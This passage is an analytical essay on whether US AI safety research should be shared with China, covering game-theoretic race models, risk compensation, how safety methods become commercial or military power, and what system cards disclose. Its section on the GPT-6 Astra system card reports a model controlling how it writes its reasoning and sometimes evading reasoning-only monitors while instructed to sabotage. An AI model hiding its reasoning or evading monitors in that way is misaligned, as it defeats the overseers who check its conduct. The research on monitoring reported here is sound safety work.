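A and B measure how productive a player is at each kind of work, and the exponents α and β show how quickly results improve with more computing power. If α is ½, for example, quadrupling safety computing doubles safety, as long as performance stays the same. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the player devotes more computing power to safety. When θ is zero, better performance doesn't make safety harder. Jensen and colleagues also allow θ to be negative, for products such as self-driving cars that customers may not buy unless they are both capable and safe.

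A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The quantity s is the odds that the player avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 percent chance. In the basic version, any player can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. In a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each player loses d.

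Jensen and colleagues find that when computing power becomes cheaper for identical players, the race becomes safer if the safety tax, θ, is below α/β and more dangerous if it is above. Suppose that α and β are both ½ and that each player doubles its spending on both kinds of work. With θ at zero, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by a factor of 1.41. With θ at 1, they don't change. With θ at 2, they fall to 0.71 of their old level, because the extra performance makes safety harder faster than the extra safety work can make up for it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also get a divided result from a different model. More resources for each firm always speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but they raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market.

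Unlike cheaper computing power, a shared safety method makes only the safety work more productive, which raises the recipient's A in the equations. Jensen and colleagues do not report this case, but solving their equations for it gives a sense of how risk compensation works when two players compete. Let α and β be ½, θ and B be 1, the cost of a disaster be half the prize, and a unit of computing power cost a tenth of the prize. The sharer has an A of 20 and the rival an A of 10. When each chooses its spending as a best response to the other, the chance of a disaster is 17 percent.

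Now the sharer hands over its method, and the rival's A rises to 20. If the rival kept its spending as it was, the chance of a disaster would fall to 12.4 percent. But because safety is now easier to produce, the rival cuts its safety computing by about a quarter and increases its performance computing by about a quarter, and the chance of a disaster settles at 14 percent. Risk compensation has cancelled about a third of the reduction in risk. The rival's chance of winning the prize has also risen, from 47.7 percent to 50 percent. In this example, sharing does strengthen the rival, as critics worry, but it lowers the total risk.

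Sharing still raises the sharer's expected payoff by 0.007 of the prize, because the lower chance of a disaster is worth slightly more to it than the lost chance of winning. The rival's payoff rises by 0.046. An egoist would therefore share, but under Grieco's formula a state would refuse if k, its sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, exceeded about 0.18, so even a modest concern for rank would prevent sharing. These figures depend on values picked for illustration and are not estimates for the United States and China.

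### Whom to subsidize

Jensen and colleagues also consider a government or company that subsidizes computing power for only one player. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the subsidizer wants, because the other player can no longer compete seriously and the favoured one can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk, for the same reason that making computing power cheaper for everyone can.

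When one player is better at producing performance, which player to subsidize again depends on the safety tax. If any player can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidizing the less productive player is better, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners. If θ is high, subsidizing the more productive player is better, because a wider lead eases the pressure on it, though no subsidy does best in the high-tax cases that Jensen and colleagues plot. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive player is better whenever θ exceeds −1, which covers every case in which safety reduces performance.

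These results apply to sharing a safety method that also improves capability, as training with human feedback does, because sharing it works partly like subsidizing the rival's performance. If the safety tax is high, which Jensen and colleagues think is more likely, both sides become less careful when a weaker rival catches up. In the model, this gives Washington a reason to withhold the method even if it does not care about rank. If the tax is low, the method would be worth sharing.

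In the model, it is better to help the more careful player only under certain conditions. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one player is more careful because it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than the other does, it is better to subsidize the careful player. If their beliefs are closer, that subsidy can increase the risk. If the careful player is instead the one who expects a disaster to be worse, it is often better to subsidize the less careful player, who feels competitive pressure more strongly and relaxes more when it gets ahead. The careful player won't cut safety much to keep up. An American official who is sure that Chinese developers are more reckless can't conclude from this alone that they should get less help.

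### When competition absorbs the gain

Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe set out a related model in a 2022 working paper on the welfare effects of trading safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version, introduces it with a hypothetical case. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as dangerous as before. Each company could have kept its old level of performance and been safer, but to beat its rivals it chose a higher level of performance that used up the whole safety gain.

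In this model, the gain can disappear completely, but total risk rises above its old level only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the contest follows one particular formula for who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls such a rise highly unlikely in practice. The model also has a point beyond which increasing performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety reach this point, and because they can't respond to a safety improvement by increasing performance further, the improvement always lowers the risk. Small improvements may therefore do the most good among reckless developers. Moderately careful developers can offset small improvements by increasing performance, so only large improvements are sure to help there.

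The preliminary draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies a similar idea to two states competing to be the first to use a new technology. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a cautious version, or use a more capable version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Making the technology safer lowers the risk of any given version but tempts states to choose more dangerous ones, sometimes enough to raise the total risk. Beyond a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowers the total risk.

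Stafford and colleagues find that this level is lower when the two states are more hostile. Hostile states are already more willing to use a dangerous version, so a safety improvement does less to reduce their caution. Hostility increases the overall risk of disaster, but it also makes a given safety insight more likely to help. For the United States and China, this is a reason to doubt that sharing would increase the risk of accidents. It does not ease concerns about relative strength, and it assumes that both sides are already taking most of the risks they are willing to take. But RAND describes Chinese organizations that would use AI in sensitive roles if it were more reliable, which suggests that safety improvements could still make China considerably less cautious.

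### Less danger or faster safety research

Two ways of improving safety can have opposite effects on a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. There is no danger unless a firm's capability exceeds the threshold, in which case both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms may race or pace themselves by keeping level with the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

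A higher chance of disaster above the threshold favours pacing, so a method that lowers that chance favours racing. Suppose a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's lowers them at a rate of 1, g is ½, and the rate of disaster above the threshold is constant. Of the two patterns, only racing can last if the disaster rate is below 0.5, only pacing can last if it is above 1, and either can last in between. At a rate of 1.2 the firms pace, and no disaster occurs. A shared method that halves the rate to 0.6 makes a permanent race possible, and such a race eventually ends in disaster.

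Raising g has the opposite effect. If sharing leaves the rate of disaster at 0.6 but speeds up safety research so that g rises from ½ to ¾, the two boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing can no longer last. The firms gain less by running ahead of a threshold that is moving quickly. In this model, exchanging tools and results that speed up both sides' safety research is better than sharing a protection that only makes it less dangerous to get ahead of that research. In practice a single method may do both, and it would be hard to tell which effect was larger.

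Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, explain why low danger has this effect. When the risk is small compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is large, the firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too, so an agreement or the ability to observe each other can help both stop.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) looks at three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A laboratory slows down when the danger avoided by a month's delay is worth more to it than arriving a month earlier. In Gan's main scenario, the two balance when each laboratory spends half its computing power on capability research and a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If a shared method halved the hazard at every stage, a month's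 delay would lower the cumulative hazard by only about 0.04. The commercial prize for arriving first would not change, so each laboratory would want to speed up.

More safety work still helps in Gan's scenario, where the laboratories start by using 5 percent of their computing power for safety. Requiring each to use 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, whereas a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1 percent. Gan takes the starting points from a published scenario and doesn't present them as estimates. The comparison suggests that sharing safety methods could reduce accidents in a race between rivals and still be a poor substitute for an agreement on the pace of research, which Washington and Beijing would find much harder to reach.

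Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay deployment to free-ride on what its rivals' experiments reveal. A Chinese ministry that was offered an American safety method might likewise wait to see how American agencies fared with it.

### What is missing from the evidence

Most of these models describe developers who choose how fast or how well to build, while RAND's argument is largely about the organizations that use the result. A hospital administrator or a general deciding whether to trust an AI system is not racing for a single prize, and may respond to better safeguards more like an ordinary driver than a racing driver. The model by Stafford and colleagues comes closest to RAND's argument because its states decide when to deploy a technology, but each state has only one technology and one prize to win.

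The Jensen model assumes that players choose once, know each other's abilities, and care about safety only because a disaster would deny them the prize and might harm them in other ways. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations in general, so they tested each claim at a finite number of parameter values, and they describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. They also acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

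The most important number, θ, is an assumption in their paper. Anthropic's classifiers show how one might begin to measure it, since the extra computation they need is a safety tax for one safeguard on one generation of models. But θ describes how the burden grows as models improve, so estimating it would mean holding several generations to the same safety standard and measuring the burden on each. A safeguard that imposes little burden today could have a high θ if that burden grew sharply with every new model, and RAND's concern would then be different from what today's burden suggests.

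*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people respond to the danger itself, using a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices were faster and earned more, but carried a private risk that the experimenters varied. Participants often chose the unsafe option at every level of risk, including the highest maximum of 0.9. People who do so even at that level have little caution for a safety method to erode, which fits the finding that reckless competitors compensate least. But the players were individuals, many of them recruited in South Africa and Poland, and their behaviour may not carry over to laboratories or governments, which have lawyers, customers and longer institutional memories.

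A direct test would need to track AI developers before and after a safeguard became cheaper, recording when they released their models, how many organizations used them and for what, and how often something went wrong. Release dates alone wouldn't be enough, since a developer that released sooner might also have had better models or a more aggressive competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that firms that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious ones, and that there is limited evidence on how well the common safety measures adopted by leading developers work over the long term. China's mandatory incident reporting might eventually make accident figures from commercial users there available. RAND worries most about military uses, and outsiders are unlikely to see the figures for those.

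## When a safety result turns into economic or military power

A safety method that reduced accidents in China could still worry an American official if it also made China richer or better armed. The size of that effect depends on the method's convertibility, the ease with which a state can turn a gain in one field into economic or military power. Grieco expected states to watch a partner's share of the gains more closely when those gains are easy to convert. He had trade rules in mind, though, and his formula doesn't help identify which safety methods are convertible.

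A safety result can add to a rival's economic or military power in three ways. It may improve the rival's model through better training, make the model dependable enough for customers or armed forces that would have refused an erratic one, or save work, which frees staff and computing power for other uses. The rival gains most from better training if it already has a strong model, from dependability if its customers have doubts, and from saved work if it was spending a lot on safety.

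### Training that improves the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety technique that also made models better products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, GPT-3 produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 towards higher scores. The three steps used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, which is little data by the standards of the field.

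On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only what the user supplied, the trained model made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for the original. It gave about a quarter fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, though it did no better on two tests of social bias. It was also much more useful, and raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The small model was better at doing what people asked, which customers pay for, even though it had no more knowledge than the large one. A company short of chips would therefore value such a method highly even if it had no interest in safety.

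The training also made the model worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that small models did worse on a wide range of tests after the training, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters mostly did better. Models already specialized in code also improved at programming. Bai and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, concluded that the training does not compromise the abilities of large models. By contrast, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a substantial loss on standard tests, which grew as the models scored better on human preferences.

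These results are compatible if human feedback mostly draws out abilities a model already has. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) takes this view and attributes most of a model's abilities to pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. A rival without a strong pretrained model would then gain little from the method, but several Chinese companies have large models and would gain a good deal.

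A recipient can also adopt the commercially useful part of a safety method and skip the part that prevents harm. Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. A developer who learns the method can still choose to train for helpfulness alone. When the paper appeared, Anthropic had already published its helpfulness data and promised to release the harmlessness data later, so for a time only the commercially valuable data was public.

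Chinese developers have documented their use of this kind of work. The clearest example is the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. In this method, a model judges answers against written principles, so far fewer human ratings are needed. DeepSeek had its model vote on open-ended answers, which no program can check for correctness, and trained it on the results. Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's average score on RewardBench, a test of how well a model picks the better of two answers, from 87.0 to 89.6. The best Claude model in the comparison scored 88.7.

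DeepSeek reports that the method significantly improved its model's performance in subjective evaluations, and describes the approach as a route to the "self-improvement" of language models. It gives no figure for the gain, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the model's quality came from Anthropic's idea. Still, an American safety method became part of a Chinese product, and DeepSeek valued it at least partly because it improved the product.

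The method also spread through academic papers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), published sixteen months after OpenAI's paper, used Chinese and English data to train models to be helpful and harmless, then compared them with ChatGPT.

There is less evidence of movement in the other direction. Bucknall and colleagues mention Microsoft's research laboratory in China, where a team led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced the field. But that was general AI research at a laboratory owned by an American company. Bucknall and colleagues give no example of a Chinese safety method that improved American models.

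### Reliability opens markets

A safety method can make a model easier to sell without changing its abilities. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to complete security assessments and file with regulators before it launches. Regulators can also examine its training data and algorithms, and it must keep policing content after launch. A technique that makes a model refuse dependably is therefore partly a way for a Chinese developer to get permission to sell it.

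According to Sheehan, China's early AI regulations were mainly about keeping control of information online, so some of what the model must refuse has nothing to do with accidents. A method developed in California to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas could also stop it from discussing a banned subject, and both refusals would help it pass the same assessment.

In early 2025, Chinese models had room to improve on safety. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, and that they were more severe and detailed. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 also did much worse than its competitors on HarmBench, a public test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. DeepSeek found that a separate "risk control system" made the service much safer, especially against jailbreaks, and advised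 other companies running R1 to build something similar.

A better American classifier might have closed much of that gap, but neither work examined whether DeepSeek had lost customers because of the unsafe answers. If buyers chose R1 because it was cheap and capable, a safer version would have attracted few new ones. Newer Chinese models may also differ greatly from R1.

Reliability matters more for an AI agent, which has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, and any mistake ruins the task. It will finish a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. A safety method that removes a quarter of the mistakes would raise that to about 47 percent. On tasks this long, an increase in reliability is nearly the same as an increase in ability, and a customer would see the agent complete over a quarter more of its work.

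The evidence that safety results become military power is weaker. RAND cites no case in which a Chinese military unit adopted an AI system because a safety method had made it trustworthy. Such a case would probably be secret, so we can infer little from its absence in a public commentary. Safety methods would also differ in their usefulness to an army, with a technique for drone swarms probably more useful than a chatbot filter.

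Money from new customers is also harder to turn into better AI in China than elsewhere. An American company that earns more can buy more advanced chips, but export controls limit what a Chinese company can buy. As long as the controls hold, they make commercial gains harder to convert, but they have much less effect on the conversion of military gains.

### Work the rival no longer has to do

A developer that can read how someone else solved a problem doesn't have to solve it independently. *DeepSeek-R1* relies on published benchmarks built by outside researchers. Without them, DeepSeek would have had to build its own. Constitutional AI saves labour more directly, because the model does some of the judging that OpenAI had hired contractors to do.

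A rival can't free more staff and computing power than it was spending on safety. In Gan's scenario, laboratories begin by giving 5 percent of their computing power to safety. If a borrowed method let one of them halve that share, computing for capability would rise from 95 to 97.5 percent of the total, a gain of 2.6 percent. The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 GPU hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and 2.5 percent of that would be about 70,000 hours. A laboratory that started at 25 percent and halved its share would increase its capability computing by a sixth. Freed resources are therefore a bigger concern when the rival is careful, so they give less support to withholding research from a rival because it is reckless.

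A safety method that adds work can even slow a reckless rival a little while making it safer. If the rival had never planned to guard against jailbreaks, adopting Anthropic's first classifiers would have taken extra computing power without freeing any resources.

Staff may matter more than chips here. Researchers who can train models on human ratings can also train them to write code, so a company that no longer needs them for the ratings work can move them to coding models. None of the Chinese papers reports how many people a borrowed method freed up, and companies rarely publish such figures, so the saving is plausible but hard to estimate.

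Washington also has limited control over what Chinese companies can borrow. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, DeepSeek among them, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If the accusation is true, these firms have a way to copy what American models do whether or not anyone publishes a safety paper.

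### Which research Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to sort safety research by what a rival might gain from it. They list four risks of cooperating. The work could advance the most dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, which would trouble a state that wanted to be the only one to have them. It could improve the rival's capabilities relative to the state's own, which is the relative-gains objection in technical form. It could expose sensitive information, and it could give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. Only the first two involve conversion in this section's sense.

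They then apply the four risks to four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. They consider it relatively safe because confirming a claim seldom shows anyone how to build a better model. But they warn that formal methods that prove properties of a system might reveal abilities its developers didn't know about, that inspectors in a data centre might learn what hardware and security it has, and that a partner that helped design the checking mechanism might build in a way to cheat it. To address the last problem, they suggest developing the mechanism in the open and paying people to find flaws.

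Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents, are judged similarly. Writing down what both sides already know teaches neither of them much, and neither needs access to the other's systems to do it.

Shared infrastructure is more troubling because it has so many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues note, however, that so much AI infrastructure already exists that a little more may not change much, and that a state would find it easier to notice a rival's progress on a system they both used.

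Evaluations carry a less obvious danger. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do need techniques for getting its best performance, and the developer can use those techniques too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks. Developers later wrote it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Rivals could avoid most of this danger by testing for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers. Bucknall and colleagues also think that evaluating the systems that monitor a model is safer than evaluating the model itself, which would count in favour of joint work on testing classifiers like Anthropic's.

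Bucknall and colleagues' ranking is persuasive about techniques that improve models but less complete about reliability. They mention that others could reuse safety advances to make a system fit for deployment, but they barely consider this when assessing the four areas. A protocol contains no technical secrets, yet if Washington and Beijing recognized the same safety standard, a Chinese company could show a hospital in Brazil that its model met it. Verification could have the same effect, since a buyer who can check a developer's claims has less reason to avoid an unfamiliar supplier. Bucknall and colleagues note that states use standards to promote their own industries, and that Chinese actors have pushed standards favouring Chinese firms through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but they regard such misuse as the exception.

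### Weighing safety against capability

Comparing a method's effects on safety and capabilities predates the current debate about China. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) worried that researchers could improve a safety score simply by building a more capable model. They called the extra capability a "capabilities externality" and asked researchers to improve the "safety-capabilities ratio", the balance between the two.

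Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the ability to recognize an input unlike anything in the training data. Models that are better at classifying ordinary images also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher who raises accuracy will usually raise the safety score without doing anything specific to safety. A method that improves detection without changing accuracy does improve safety relative to general ability. To distinguish the two cases, Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure both the safety goal and general ability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images or scores in video games.

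"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" cautions against training models on human preferences, because people prefer smarter models. It raises a similar concern about truthfulness, since making a model more accurate also makes it more capable. It therefore recommends work on honesty and on calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right.

Critics might object that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many companies at the time had no credible safety effort, and that researchers should guard against the problem in future. That reply was reasonable in 2022 but is now dated. Several leading developers have since published safety frameworks, and an American official would now worry, among other things, about earlier releases in China. The ratio was also meant to reduce the danger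 from AI as a whole, and it does not account for who ends up with the method.

### Why a good ratio is not enough

Sheehan's technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable has a safety-to-capability ratio of 12.5. Whether that is high enough to justify sharing the technique depends partly on how close the rival is.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some index of capability and the leader already uses the technique. A rival at 80 that adopts it moves to 81.6 and closes 8 percent of the gap, while a rival at 97 moves to 98.9 and closes almost two-thirds of it. Now suppose luck can shift the gap by up to 10 points in either direction before the lead matters, with every shift equally likely. The technique then raises the close rival's chance of coming out ahead from 35 percent to nearly 45 percent, while the distant rival has no chance either way.

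The leader gives up nothing by sharing with the distant rival and almost a tenth of the value of being ahead by sharing with the close one. In both cases, it avoids a quarter of the harm that the rival's AI would have done to it. Sharing with the distant rival is therefore worthwhile if there would have been any harm, but sharing with the close rival is worthwhile only if the harm would have exceeded about 39 percent of the value of the lead. The numbers are invented, but they show that the right decision may differ even when the ratio is 12.5 in both cases.

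China looks more like the close rival. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. For an official who shares that view, a 2 percent gain matters even when it comes with a much larger gain in safety.

The ratio of safety gains to capability gains does not capture the economic value of reliability. Suppose a technique cuts a model's serious errors by 25 percent and makes it no more capable, so that the ratio is infinite. A group of hospitals will buy only a system that makes at most 1 serious error in 1,000 cases, and the rival's system makes 1.2. The technique lowers that to 0.9, and the rival can sell to all of them. If the rival's system had made 4 errors in 1,000, the technique would have lowered that to 3, and the rival would still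 have sold nothing. Neither of the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed would distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on the buyer's threshold.

The loss to the United States would also depend on the buyers. If the hospitals are in Chengdu and had no American system to choose, American companies lose little and Chinese patients get better care. If they are in Jakarta and were about to sign with an American company, that company loses the sale. The loss to the United States would be larger still if the buyer were an army with a similar rule about errors. Sheehan had tests for dangerous capabilities in mind when he gave his example. Few customers buy a product because its developer can test it for knowledge of how to design a pathogen, so his ratio is a better guide for those tests than for a technique that made agents more reliable.

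## What published safety research reveals about its author

A published test of whether a model knows how to design a pathogen gives a rival little to sell. But if the author also publishes its own model's score, the rival learns how much that model knows. Such scores appear in research papers and in system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with new models. An analyst in a rival's intelligence service could search these documents for signs of an unreleased model, evidence of what the author's models can do and how much of the author's research they carry out, and gaps in the author's safeguards. The rival might then race harder, relax its efforts or attack, even without copying any of the research.

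### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level in its safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It slowed the release to add safety testing and released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The August safety warning also gave competitors almost four weeks' notice that OpenAI had a model well beyond its earlier ones.

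OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at the critical level can find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supplied source code and standard tools, but no ideas of their own. Astra broke into a build of the browser in 29 hours. When the experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. A foreign security agency can compare those times with its own teams' times.

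A rival can also learn the limits of Astra's ability. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 problems in finding and exploiting flaws in real products. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The system card also indicates how far OpenAI can automate its own research. In one test, Astra had to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78 percent, which OpenAI considers below its threshold for a high level of self-improvement ability. In another test, a model has to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, so a rival learns that OpenAI has such hardware and wants AI to program it.

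The most sensitive findings concern monitoring. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI uses other models to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI told its models how to write their reasoning, for example by alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 61 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16 percent. A model that can control how it writes its reasoning might also be able to hide things in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage realistic copies of OpenAI's systems, Astra could sometimes evade monitors, especially those with access only to its reasoning. It almost never evaded a monitor that also had access to its actions and was set to raise the alarm readily.

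Someone planning to misuse Astra could learn from the system card which monitor is weakest, and could find there the name of a product interface that the new monitoring doesn't cover. A Chinese developer building its own monitors could learn from the same paragraphs not to rely on reasoning alone, which would make its models safer without making them more capable.

OpenAI says much less about how it built Astra. It mentions diverse data and reinforcement learning, but not the model's size or the computing power used to train it. The company attributes Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques, which it doesn't explain. A rival therefore learns a lot about OpenAI's position but little that would help it catch up.

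Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. On 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent if refusals count as correct. The expert baseline is 80 percent. Because Astra's safety training makes it refuse some questions, a reader can't tell whether it knows more or less than the experts.

### Anthropic's paper on automated researchers

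Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to research fixes for ten common alignment failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from public safety tests. It then tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours. The system rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

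Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Claude cost about $4 an hour, against the $150 paid to the humans. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the setup favoured Claude. The humans had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, while Claude's result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck.

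A competitor would probably be more interested in another experiment, in which Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised its score on a test of behaviour to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, while one published method for an open model used roughly 300,000. A competitor can infer that alignment training may need far less data and labour than it had planned for, and that a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one.

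A rival can use the paper's method as well as draw inferences from the paper. Chen and colleagues released their code, and several of the models they improved were Chinese, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so a developer in Hangzhou would hardly have to adapt the method.

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that public tests or automated audits can measure, so their paper does not show that Anthropic has automated alignment research in general. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that people find hard to check, where AI agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither the agents nor humans notice. Chen and colleagues also do not describe Anthropic's full alignment training, which a competitor would presumably most like to know about.

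### What outsiders would find out anyway

The harm from publishing depends on how much a rival learns beyond what it would have known anyway. Once a model is on sale, publishing reveals very little more about its general ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports scores of 98 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It confirmed the 99.9 percent score, but only with software that used features OpenAI had designed. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard software. The foundation's results would have given a rival a better estimate of Astra's ability than OpenAI's announcement did.

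Chen and colleagues didn't need internal data to show that Sonnet 5 was weaker than Opus 4.8. They used the two models' scores, 156 and 158, from an index kept by the research organization Epoch AI.

Outsiders can't easily discover how a model behaves with its refusals switched off, how it performs on a company's private research problems, or how often it evades internal monitors. Irregular and the biosecurity group SecureBio could test Astra before its release only because OpenAI let them. These hard-to-discover facts are also the ones that regulators, customers and other safety researchers most need. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the safety disclosures were more consequential than the gains OpenAI advertised. Independent testing therefore weakens the case for keeping ordinary capability scores secret, but it has little bearing on the case for withholding facts that outsiders can't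 easily discover.

Chinese readers may depend on publications more than other readers do. OpenAI is taking steps to keep Astra's advanced hacking abilities from "high-risk entities" and "high-risk jurisdictions". If China is one of those jurisdictions, its researchers can't easily repeat the hacking tests, and the system card becomes one of their better sources on those abilities.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

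Knowing where a competitor stands could make a race more dangerous. The best-known argument for this is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

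Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all capabilities. With two teams, a team that knows nothing chooses a safety level of μ/2e, and a team that knows only its own capability chooses c/(1 + e). When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by e. No team chooses a safety level above 1. The leader picks the highest safety level at which the laggard would still rather lose than cut enough corners to win.

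Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Solving the equations for two teams gives the average chance of a disaster in two cases:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = ½, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but it isn't realistic because laboratories constantly test their own models. Publication moves teams from the second row to the third, which raises the danger when enmity is complete and lowers it in the other case.

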